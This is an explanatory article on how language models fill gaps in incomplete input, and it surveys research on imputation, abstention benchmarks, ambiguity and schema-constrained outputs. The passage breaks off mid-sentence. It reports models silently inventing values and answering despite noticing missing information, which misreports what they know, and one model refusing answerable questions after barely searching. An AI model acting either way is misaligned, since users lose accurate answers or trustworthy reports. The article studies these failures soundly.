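# How language models fill in incomplete input and what users can see of the gaps

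## What it means for a model to fill a gap

A large language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and when someone gives it a question, a form or half a letter, it produces text that is likely to follow. What people give it is often incomplete. A clinic's record, for example, might look like this:

| Patient | Age | Weight (kg) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
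|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 58 | 81 | |

A nurse asks a model for a one-line summary that includes the blood pressure, but the record has no reading. The model can respond in four ways. It can write "systolic pressure 130" without indicating that the value is not in the record, which is a *silent completion*. It can write "systolic pressure about 130 (assumed, no reading on file)", which is a *flagged completion*. It can leave the value out and say that the record has none, which is an *abstention*. Or it can ask the nurse whether a reading exists.

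A nurse who receives the silent completion cannot tell it from a summary of a full record, because the two would be worded identically. Opening the record would expose the gap, but the nurse wanted a summary to avoid opening it. Even if the value of 130 is correct, it is still a silent completion, because the model did not get it from the record.

### Gaps in the input and gaps in knowledge

A gap is information that the task needs and the input does not supply. The *blank* cell above is the easiest kind to notice, since the text contains both the label and the empty space after it. If the clinic's software had exported no pressure column at all, the value would be *absent*, and only a comparison of the request with the record would reveal the gap. Input can also be *truncated*, as when a size limit cuts the file after "Systolic blood pressure: 1" and any reading from 100 to 199 fits. A cut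 at the end of a paragraph is harder to notice than one in the middle of a number, because the document looks finished.

*Ambiguous* input has too many candidates. Suppose the record holds two readings from the same morning, 128 and 151, and the nurse asks for "the" pressure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. The paper leaves such cases outside its theory because nobody could judge the answer wrong from the prompt and the response alone.

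Their theory deals with gaps in a model's knowledge, where the request is complete and an answer exists but the model did not learn it in training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Better training or a web search could supply that date, but not the blood pressure of patient 0417, which is either on a slip of paper in the clinic or not recorded anywhere.

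A model's knowledge can sometimes fill a gap in the input. A model that finds a blank after "capital of France" will fill in Paris, and few people would object. But the input and the model's knowledge can both be incomplete. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, report asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for without giving any context. The answer they had in mind was the Production Guild of Great Britain, a fact the models lacked. One chatbot answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT did note that the letters can mean different things, but it still settled on one meaning. None of the three asked for more context.

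### Imputation

In statistics, *imputation* means replacing missing data, such as the answers to skipped survey questions, with estimated values. Single imputation puts one value in each blank, and the analysis then treats it as a measurement. Multiple imputation fills each blank several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed copy of the data, and uses the differences between the results to estimate how much uncertainty the missing data adds.

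Say that the nurse wants to know the patient's usual systolic pressure. A single reading is an imperfect guide to it, because blood pressure moves about during the day. Let the variance of a reading around the usual value be 25, which gives a standard error of 5 (the square root). This is the within-completion variance, *U*, and it would be there even if the record were full. Now suppose that patients of the same age and weight suggest three plausible completions: 120, 130 and 140. Their mean is 130. They differ from it by −10, 0 and 10, so the between-completion variance is

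B = (100 + 0 + 100) / (3 − 1) = 100.

Donald Rubin, the statistician who set out multiple imputation in a book of 1987, gave the rule for combining the two. With *m* completions, the total variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B = 25 + (4/3) × 100 ≈ 158,

and the standard error is about 12.6. The 1/m is there because the mean of three completions only approximates the mean that an unlimited number would give. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, warns that leaving this term out makes confidence intervals too short. Statisticians normally apply the rule to an estimate from a whole dataset, such as an average income; the one-patient version keeps the arithmetic small.

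Someone who types 130 into the empty cell and forgets where it came from will report a standard error of 5, and a range of two standard errors either side of 130 will run from 120 to 140. With the uncertainty from the missing data included, the range runs from about 105 to 155, and a proper interval would be wider because there are so few completions. The same textbook section also defines the share of total variance due to the missing data, which here is 133/158, or 0.84. When that share is above one half, the method of filling the blank influences the result more than the analysis does.

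Filling gaps with average values distorts results even across many records. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) gives the example of body mass index. If an analyst replaces every missing value with the average for similar people, the filled-in values cluster around the middle, and the survey underestimates how common obesity is.

The same paper, which goes on to test the idea on a model by cutting text from reading passages, treats a language model as an imputer that fills in the missing context and answers from it in a single pass, leaving no intermediate value to inspect. The output is one completion, 130, with *B* discarded. Asking again can recover some of the spread. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 are three completions of one blank, and their disagreement, which a user who asked only once would not see, is a good sign that the model had no sound basis for any of them.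 *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term *confabulation* for this pattern, in which a model answers without sufficient knowledge and its answers conflict from one attempt to the next.

### Why models complete by default

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the model over real documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the resulting model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

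This procedure has no separate step for leaving a blank. "No reading on file" is a string of tokens like any other, and it appears only if the model selects it instead of a number. In ordinary medical writing, a number nearly always follows the words "systolic pressure", so numbers start out much more probable.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem for facts. They consider a test that uses the model's own probabilities to sort true statements from random plausible falsehoods, with equal numbers of each. A pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its failure rate on this test, provided that its probabilities are reasonably accurate overall and that wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Sorting good spelling from bad is easy, so the bound for spelling is close to zero. For birthdays that never occurred in the training text, sorting is no better than guessing,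 so the failure rate is near one half and the bound is near 100%. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. These results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

A second stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions and could also teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think that grading discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Even a birthday guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

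Now subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if more likely right than | Score of a guess with p = 0.3 | Score of a guess with p = 0.8 | Score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
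| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 article.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI, where most of the team worked, shows how this affects rankings in a table in its summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, one model abstained 1% of the time and got 75% of the questions wrong. Another abstained 52% of the time and got 26% wrong. The first model therefore ranks slightly higher on accuracy, with about 24% right against 22%. Subtracting one point for each error gives the models scores of −51 and −4 per hundred questions.

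The 2026 article tested the effect of telling models the penalty for a wrong answer, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models of late 2025. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The experiment shows that stating the penalty changes behaviour. Because it prompted finished models and didn't retrain any, it doesn't establish the larger claim that years of accuracy-only grading produced the habit of guessing, though that claim is plausible.

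Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject that claim. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind these models, must output a token at every step and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so it can only do what OpenAI calls guessing. If training rewards abstention, they argue, the model learns it as one more pattern of words and reproduces it in contexts that resemble its training, with no check on whether the fact is there. In their view, incentives therefore change the style of the output but not the cause of the guessing. Their remedy is an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails.

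A language model must always output tokens, but it doesn't follow that it must invent an answer, because it can output the tokens "no reading on file". Ackermann and Emanuilov in effect concede this when they call abstention a learned pattern. Models differ greatly in whether they abstain at the right moments. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with explicit permission to answer "NA". About 66% of the answers were "NA", and 33.6% put the nonexistent species into a category. The rate of invention ranged from 0.5% to 92% across individual models. All of these models generate text, so the need to generate text cannot by itself explain that range. The result doesn't confirm the grading account either, since the models differ in size, training data and much else. Ackermann and Emanuilov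 present their own position in a preprint and support it largely with their earlier papers. An oracle that works wherever a store of facts exists also gives little evidence of what training could achieve without one.

Their objection is even weaker for a gap in the input, because an empty cell is visible in the prompt and a model can report it without access to the limits of its own knowledge. The grading argument, however, carries over easily. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2026 that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit to a response that requests clarification, so a response that asks the nurse for the reading scores zero, just like one that gives no answer.

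### Token probability, stated confidence and calibration

A model computes probabilities at every step, but it can't necessarily use them to report how doubtful 130 is, because "confidence" refers to several different things that don't always match. *Token probability* is the number that the model assigns to a candidate next token. It describes a piece of text and may reveal little about the answer as a whole, because "130", "about 130" and "one hundred and thirty" share one meaning and divide the probability between them. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when it describes its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates that sentence in the same way as it generates the 130.

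*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. A model's token probabilities and stated confidence can be checked in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but charts reprinted in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues show that it was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred outputs. Good calibration does not prevent silent completion. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but if the software then draws one date and prints it, the date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

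The reader of that date sees none of this. The software computes token probabilities as it chooses each token, and some programming interfaces pass them on to developers, as van Buuren notes, but an ordinary chat window shows only the text. Stated confidence appears if the user or the product's designer asks for it and the output has room for it. Under constrained decoding, where the software permits only tokens that fit a required form, a number field may accept a value such as 130 but no statement of confidence. A single answer can't show calibration, because measuring it takes many answers and somebody who knows which of them were right. A product could shade doubtful values, or print beside the pressure how often the system's values for empty cells have proved correct, but without an addition like these the nurse sees only the number.

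## Reading passages with parts removed

An experimenter who deletes part of a text before a model reads it knows what is missing and can check whether the model's answers show the gap. Van Buuren did this with 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers are short phrases in the text. For each paragraph, he chose one question and supplied the whole text, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10% or nothing at all. He asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the question in ten separate requests at each length and limited each answer to one to three words.

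### Ten answers to one question

One question asks for the theme of Super Bowl 50. With the full paragraph, the model always answered "Golden anniversary", which is correct. Without it, 40% of the answers were "Celebration of Champions", while "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers" made up 20% each.

*Sampling confidence* is the share of the most common answer, which is 0.4 here. It comes from counting repeated answers, so it is neither the token probability nor the stated confidence described earlier. *Response entropy* measures how widely all the answers spread. If p_k is the share of answer k, then

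H = −Σ p_k ln p_k = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.367 + 0.966 ≈ 1.33.

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) when all ten differ. Sampling confidence depends only on how many answers match the top one. It is 0.5 both when the ten answers split five against five and when five agree and the other five are all different, but entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. In van Buuren's analogy, entropy takes the place of between-completion variance in Rubin's rule, since phrases have no variance.

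The *resolution ratio* compares the entropy with some text, H, to the entropy with none, H₀:

ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀,

with negative values set to zero. For the Super Bowl question the full paragraph takes entropy from 1.33 to 0, so the ratio is 1. If a shortened paragraph left the model evenly split between two answers, the ratio would be (1.33 − 0.69)/1.33, or 0.48. Over all 400 questions, the full paragraph removed about 80% of the entropy. A developer can calculate the ratio without knowing the right answer, because it needs only a second set of answers from a run without the text.

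Van Buuren also looked separately at the context-sensitive subset, 148 questions on which the paragraph made a large difference. With no text, accuracy on these fell to 0.05, but confidence was still 0.52, meaning that on average about half of the ten answers agreed with each other. Van Buuren calls this confidence high, which is debatable, since anyone who saw all ten answers would notice that about half differed from the most common one. But software that treated 0.52 as the chance of being right would overestimate that chance about tenfold.

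Entropy rose as the text shrank. The paper acknowledges that this is partly built into the subset, which included only questions whose entropy was at least 0.5 without the text and close to zero with it. The full sample is a fairer test, and there entropy tracks accuracy modestly better than confidence does. With half of the text removed, a curve fitted to entropy explains 24% of the variation in accuracy, and one fitted to confidence explains 19%.

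### The same wrong answer every time

Another question asks what AFC stands for. The paragraph is about American football, and the answer is "American Football Conference". Without the paragraph, the model repeatedly answered "Asian Football Confederation". Van Buuren calls this pattern *biased*, meaning that the model answers correctly with the full text but gives the same wrong answer each time without it. This happened on 41 of the 400 questions.

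Confidence on these questions is 1 and entropy is 0, so asking again reveals nothing. The resolution ratio also fails, because it is defined as zero when H₀ is zero. The text changed the answer from wrong to right here, but the ratio is the same as for a text that makes no difference.

On 54 other questions, the model gave the correct answer with or without the paragraph, presumably because it had learned the answer in training. These also have an entropy of zero. Someone who saw ten identical answers could not tell the two groups apart, and the answer was wrong for 43% of the 95 questions in them. Van Buuren classed 175 questions as uncertain, meaning that the model was right with the text and gave varied answers without it. The remaining 130 fit none of these descriptions.

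Someone using this system normally would have seen one answer of up to three words. A product could ask the same question ten times and show how the answers differ, at about ten times the cost. This would reveal many of the gaps in the uncertain group but none in the biased group.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to other systems, because the experiment covered only one small, older model and one kind of question. It calculated entropy by matching strings after light cleanup, so two phrasings of the same answer can count as disagreement. It removed text only from the end, so some passages probably still contained the sentence needed to answer the question. The three-word limit let the model reply "not in passage" but left almost no room to give an answer and flag that the passage didn't contain it.

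### Marking the gap in a patient record

A table, unlike a shortened paragraph, can mark a missing value, and whoever prepares the data decides whether to do so. In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested whether marking missing values changes models' predictions. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and took the latest results of up to 29 laboratory tests for each of 5,000 patients. Ten models estimated the probability that a patient would stay longer than seven days, die in hospital or return within 30 days.

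The team wrote each record in two ways. One version left out any test without a result, as developers commonly do, and the other listed the test as "Not measured during observation window". They gave the models each version with and without an extra instruction to consider why a measurement might be missing and how its absence could affect the answer.

Missing tests are informative in a hospital because doctors order tests for a reason. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which predicted better when its input included which values were missing. Eight of the model's ten strongest predictors of death were indicators that a value was missing. Filling in a plausible value for such a test, as in the blood pressure example, would discard that information.

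Information about what was missing helped the language models only in some cases. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted long stays better but deaths worse when the prompt listed the missing tests or included an instruction to reason about missing data. For Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the same instruction raised the calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual rates, by more than half.

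The evidence is weak for the paper's conclusion that larger models tend to benefit from explicit marking and that smaller ones can suffer. Kobayashi and colleagues regressed each model's improvement on the logarithm of its size. For calibration, all six size coefficients were positive, meaning larger models did better with the marks and the instruction, and the signs were the same in a second dataset, from Columbia University's hospital. However, none of these coefficients was statistically significant. For the ability to rank patients by risk, four of the six were negative. In the only two significant effects in the MIMIC-IV regressions, the instruction made predictions worse.

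Marking missing values can also let a doctor see what the model infers from them, a benefit that calibration scores don't measure. In a sample response about a 42-year-old patient, GPT-OSS 20B listed the unmeasured tests and explained what it inferred from each one. For example, nobody had measured lactate, so it inferred that the clinicians probably did not suspect severe sepsis. A doctor may disagree with that inference, but can see it in the response. The model then put the chance of a long stay at 30%. The unmarked version of the record doesn't mention lactate. The paper also cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models compared two versions of a text and often failed to find what the researchers had cut. They did better when a placeholder marked the gap.

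If an allergy list doesn't mention penicillin, either the patient tolerates penicillin or nobody asked. Readers can safely assume the patient tolerates it only if the list is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on this distinction and found that, by default, all three were more likely to answer "no" from incomplete evidence than to fail to answer "no" when complete evidence justified it. Explicit rules improved overall accuracy. Telling models that they could abstain reduced the unjustified "no" answers, but it also made them answer "unknown" more often when the evidence was complete.

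### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A silent completion can happen because the model doesn't detect the gap, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. Such failures became easier to study in 2025, when Polina Kirichenko and three colleagues published AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark's six reasons for declining: a missing premise, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a matter of taste, a question with several readings, and an answer that has changed since training. Only the missing premise and the several readings are gaps in the input. The benchmark pairs these questions with answerable ones so that a model can't score well by declining everything. In the selection used in the 2026 paper, 3,678 of 8,220 prompts were unanswerable, so always declining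 would have been right 44.7% of the time.

Kirichenko's team tested 20 models and found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, according to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a short teaching page that summarises their results. One might expect the opposite, because a model that works through a problem has more chances to notice that something is missing.

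*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) offers the explanation that reasoning models may recognise that a question is under-specified but keep reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. The frontier models in that paper did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified ones. The researchers trained two open models further with reinforcement learning, and both still answered many questions that they should have declined. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for efficient reasoning helps, which fits the idea that the trouble starts when a model keeps reasoning after it has found the gap. If a product hides the reasoning, the user sees the definite answer but not the model's remark that information is missing.

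Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they act on it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked questions with more than one reading. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table gives percentages for five of the models. The last column gives the results when the prompt also contained relevant Wikipedia passages.

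| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarification requested on ambiguous questions | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The table clearly supports the second claim, since no model asked for clarification on even 5% of the ambiguous questions. The evidence that models detect ambiguity is weaker. GPT-4.1 classified three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two. A model that acted on these judgements would often ask users needless questions, so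 part of the apparent failure to act is a failure to detect ambiguity.

The passages improved accuracy, but they usually made requests for clarification, which were already rare, even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a cue that the question is answerable. If so, connecting an assistant to more documents could improve its answers but also make it fill gaps silently more often. The test is limited because its models are old by the standards of late 2026 and its scoring treats a response that listed all three Annies as a plain answer, although a user would see the ambiguity.

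Developers sometimes check a model's confidence, rather than its words, for signs of a gap in the input. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five small open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He sorted questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that have no answer. He measured how well different signals separated these groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.64 to 0.84, but it separated answerable from unanswerable questions at only 0.54 to 0.67, so it gives developers little help in detecting questions that have no answer.

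A simple classifier that read the network's internal values scored 0.97 to 0.99 at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which suggests that the model has this information but doesn't express it. Wagner's own checks weaken that evidence. A program that only counted the words in the question scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in that dataset were often philosophical and used different vocabulary. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption, the classifier's score fell to between 0.69 and 0.78. Scores based on the model's confidence stayed near chance, and asking the model whether the question's assumption was sound scored at most 0.67.

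Telling a model to check a question's assumptions before answering can also make it dispute sound ones. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* reports that one 8-billion-parameter model given this instruction disputed 74% of the false assumptions and 57% of the sound ones. Wagner got far better precision by giving the instruction only when the internal classifier flagged a problem. A developer who runs the model can do this, but someone typing into a chat window can't.

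### When the prompt offers a way to abstain

The prompt in Su and Cardie's answering test asked only for an answer, and models might hold back if they were given the option to abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. They removed the correct option from 250 of 500 American questions and 245 of 490 African ones, and mixed these with intact questions. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, and the output format included a null value for doing so.

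The models still chose an option on 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the altered American questions, and on 53% to 82% of the African ones. A stricter prompt, stating that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing, lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 changed the most, from 75% to 29% on the American questions, but its accuracy on the intact questions also fell. The other four models lost about one point of accuracy.

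Here the patient is fully described but none of the listed options is acceptable, so the model must know enough medicine to reject them all. The second half of the study, which is closer to everyday use, includes 181 health questions that physicians had marked as low in risk but short on context. In one, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without giving any background, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. The five models answered 73% to 96% of these questions without asking for clarification. They responded much more reliably to signs of danger than to missing information. On 180 questions that were equally short on context but pointed to an emergency, they gave unsafe answers only 5% to 36% of the time.

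Two features of the design may affect these figures. The ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the five models tested, and it did best on the low-risk questions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which was also among the five, agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's judgments.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared different defects in the input. They began with questions that strong models answered correctly from a supplied text, then used language models to alter the question or the text in 176 ways. Some changes removed a necessary fact, and others introduced an ambiguity, a contradiction or a false premise. A model could answer or decline with a code for the reason, and a refusal counted as accurate only if the reason was right. The best of more than 30 models scored 73.0% with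 one document, and the best score with several documents was 47.4%.

Missing information was among the easiest defects for models to identify, but they also applied that label to other defects, often to ambiguous questions. A user who received the label for an ambiguous question would look for a document that doesn't exist, when a clearer question would have solved the problem. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 additional tokens to think, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one point. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but it did so by also declining more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

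Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain, but a high abstention rate doesn't mean a model is good at detecting gaps. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer on the list and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and OpenAI's Astra abstained on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points. Astra had the largest increase, 11 points to about 74%, and only its increase and Claude Fable 5.1's were statistically significant. Because Astra abstained so often in both conditions, its users could infer little from most abstentions about whether the correct answer was on the list.

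The strongest evidence that models can do better comes from *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which models use tools to study land changes in satellite images. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the available evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of those 36 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35, and it declined only 4.2% of the questions that asked it to recognise something in the images. Twelve questions are too few to compare the models closely, but the result shows that at least some current models can abstain when they should.

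*EarthRecord* also reports the opposite failure, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of the recognition questions, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of them in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the evidence existed but Astra had not looked at it. An unnecessary abstention at least leaves the user a visible gap to investigate, though "insufficient evidence" is misleading when the model has barely searched.

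### Questions that the material covers in part

Most of these tests treat a question as either answerable or not, but people often ask several things at once, and the supplied material may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot on this situation in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. In a typical example, a user asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the student needs and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the reference material covers only two of the three.

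There were 30 such cases, built from five questions with different parts of the material left out. Mohammadi ran each case five times on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and used a language model to judge every part of every response. In some cases, the remaining material made it easy to draw a wrong inference. For example, one version states that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for everyone.

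When the prompt only introduced the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts it did cover. Some of the 71% and 90% may be flagged rather than silent completions, because the scoring counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim. A reader could recognise these flagged completions as guesses.

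Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to answer only from the reference material and to say when the material did not cover part of the question. Unsupported claims fell to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% for Llama, but Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain. The stricter prompt in the medical study had a much smaller effect, and models still chose an option about half of the time. The tasks differ in that an admissions assistant can compare the question with a short text it has been given, while a model facing four wrong diagnoses has to rely on its own medical knowledge. The instruction also works only if the output has room to say that the material does not cover something, which a form with required fields may not have.

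The size of the drop is more reliable than the exact figures. One person wrote the cases and scoring rules and checked the judge by hand, and the first judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 itself. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same responses, the unsupported claims rose to 85% and 93% without the instruction and were 2% and 9% with it. An apparent difference in overall accuracy between the two models also disappeared.

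The stronger judge also found more cases where the models made the material sound more definite than it was, an error the instruction reduces but doesn't remove. Both models sometimes did this. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no" to a question about whether the sites allow them, and "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". By the stronger judge's count, additions of this kind and other unsupported claims still affected 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama, against 2% and 8% by the first judge's count. Such an answer is based on a real source and gives no sign that anything is missing. The student's programme may be one of the exceptions, but without the word "most" she has no reason to check.

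## Forms with required fields

Much of what models write goes to other programs, which expect a completed form. Suppose a support centre has a model read the record of each call and fill in three fields for a manager's dashboard:

| Field | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| customer_sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" |
| main_complaints | a list with at least one entry |
| representative_quote | text |

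This is a *schema*, which specifies the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. All three fields are *required*, so an output missing any of them is invalid. The sentiment field is also a *closed-list field* (programmers call it an enum), which accepts only the values on its list.

Suppose one record contains the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but has "call audio not transcribed" where the conversation should be. The customer's words are missing, and the sentiment field has no permitted value for that situation.

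### How software enforces a form

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with *constrained decoding*. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid text. After each token, it works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all others to zero.

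In the example, the model has written `"customer_sentiment": "` and the value comes next. The table shows made-up probabilities for the next word, treating each word as one token.

| Next word | No constraint | Original list | List with "insufficient_evidence" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | barred | barred |
| insufficient | 0.10 | barred | 0.25 |
| frustrated | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
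| neutral | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| satisfied | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without a constraint, the model would most likely write "unknown". The original list excludes both "unknown" and "insufficient", which together had 70% of the probability. The software divides the other three probabilities by 0.30 so that they add up to 1. This raises "frustrated" from 18% to 60%, although the input contains no new information about the customer. The output doesn't show that 70% of the probability was removed.

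The last column adds an *escape value*, a permitted entry that lets the model leave a field unanswered. It helps less than one might expect, because most of the probability the model gave to declining was on "unknown", which the software still doesn't allow. If the software always picks the most probable token, it writes "frustrated" with or without the escape value.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that for generated programs, this guarantee doesn't cover the program's meaning or even whether the model finishes writing it.

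### What vendors promise and advise

OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs, its feature for enforcing schemas, says developers needn't worry about the model omitting a required field or using a value outside a closed list. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs also lists missing required fields among the errors its feature prevents. A missing field is an error for the program that receives the form, but if a call was never transcribed, leaving the field out may be accurate.

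OpenAI's system makes developers mark every field as required, but they can make a field optional in effect by letting it accept null, the JSON value for "nothing here". For example, OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a form for extracting tasks from meeting notes, where the due date and owner can each be null if the notes don't specify them. The guide's example of a field with a fixed list of values allows a temperature unit to be null but lists only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to satisfy both rules, so a strict checker would reject null unless the developer adds it to the list.

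The guide also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. It advises developers to tell the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. A text field can hold either, but a closed-list field can do so only if the developer included that option in the list. The warning is also too narrow, because the record of an untranscribed call is relevant to the form but lacks the information needed to fill it. OpenAI's interface has a separate place for refusals, but it is for requests that the model declines on safety grounds.

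One developer described this problem in an OpenAI forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to leave an invoice's fields at their default values if there was nothing to extract. When given empty input on OpenAI's test page, the model returned a full invoice with made-up values. The developer couldn't reproduce this through the API, so it is only an anecdote. Another user noticed that the output included the year 1970, a common software default, so the model may have partly followed the instruction. Default values are a poor way to mark missing data anyway, because a person reading the invoice can't tell them from real entries.

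*Cortex COMPLETE Structured Outputs*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a different design, in which the system raises an error if it can't extract a required field. The error exposes the gap, but only if the model hasn't already filled the field with a guess.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested how much the format of the answer matters. He showed thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. He then asked how people were reacting. The input and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

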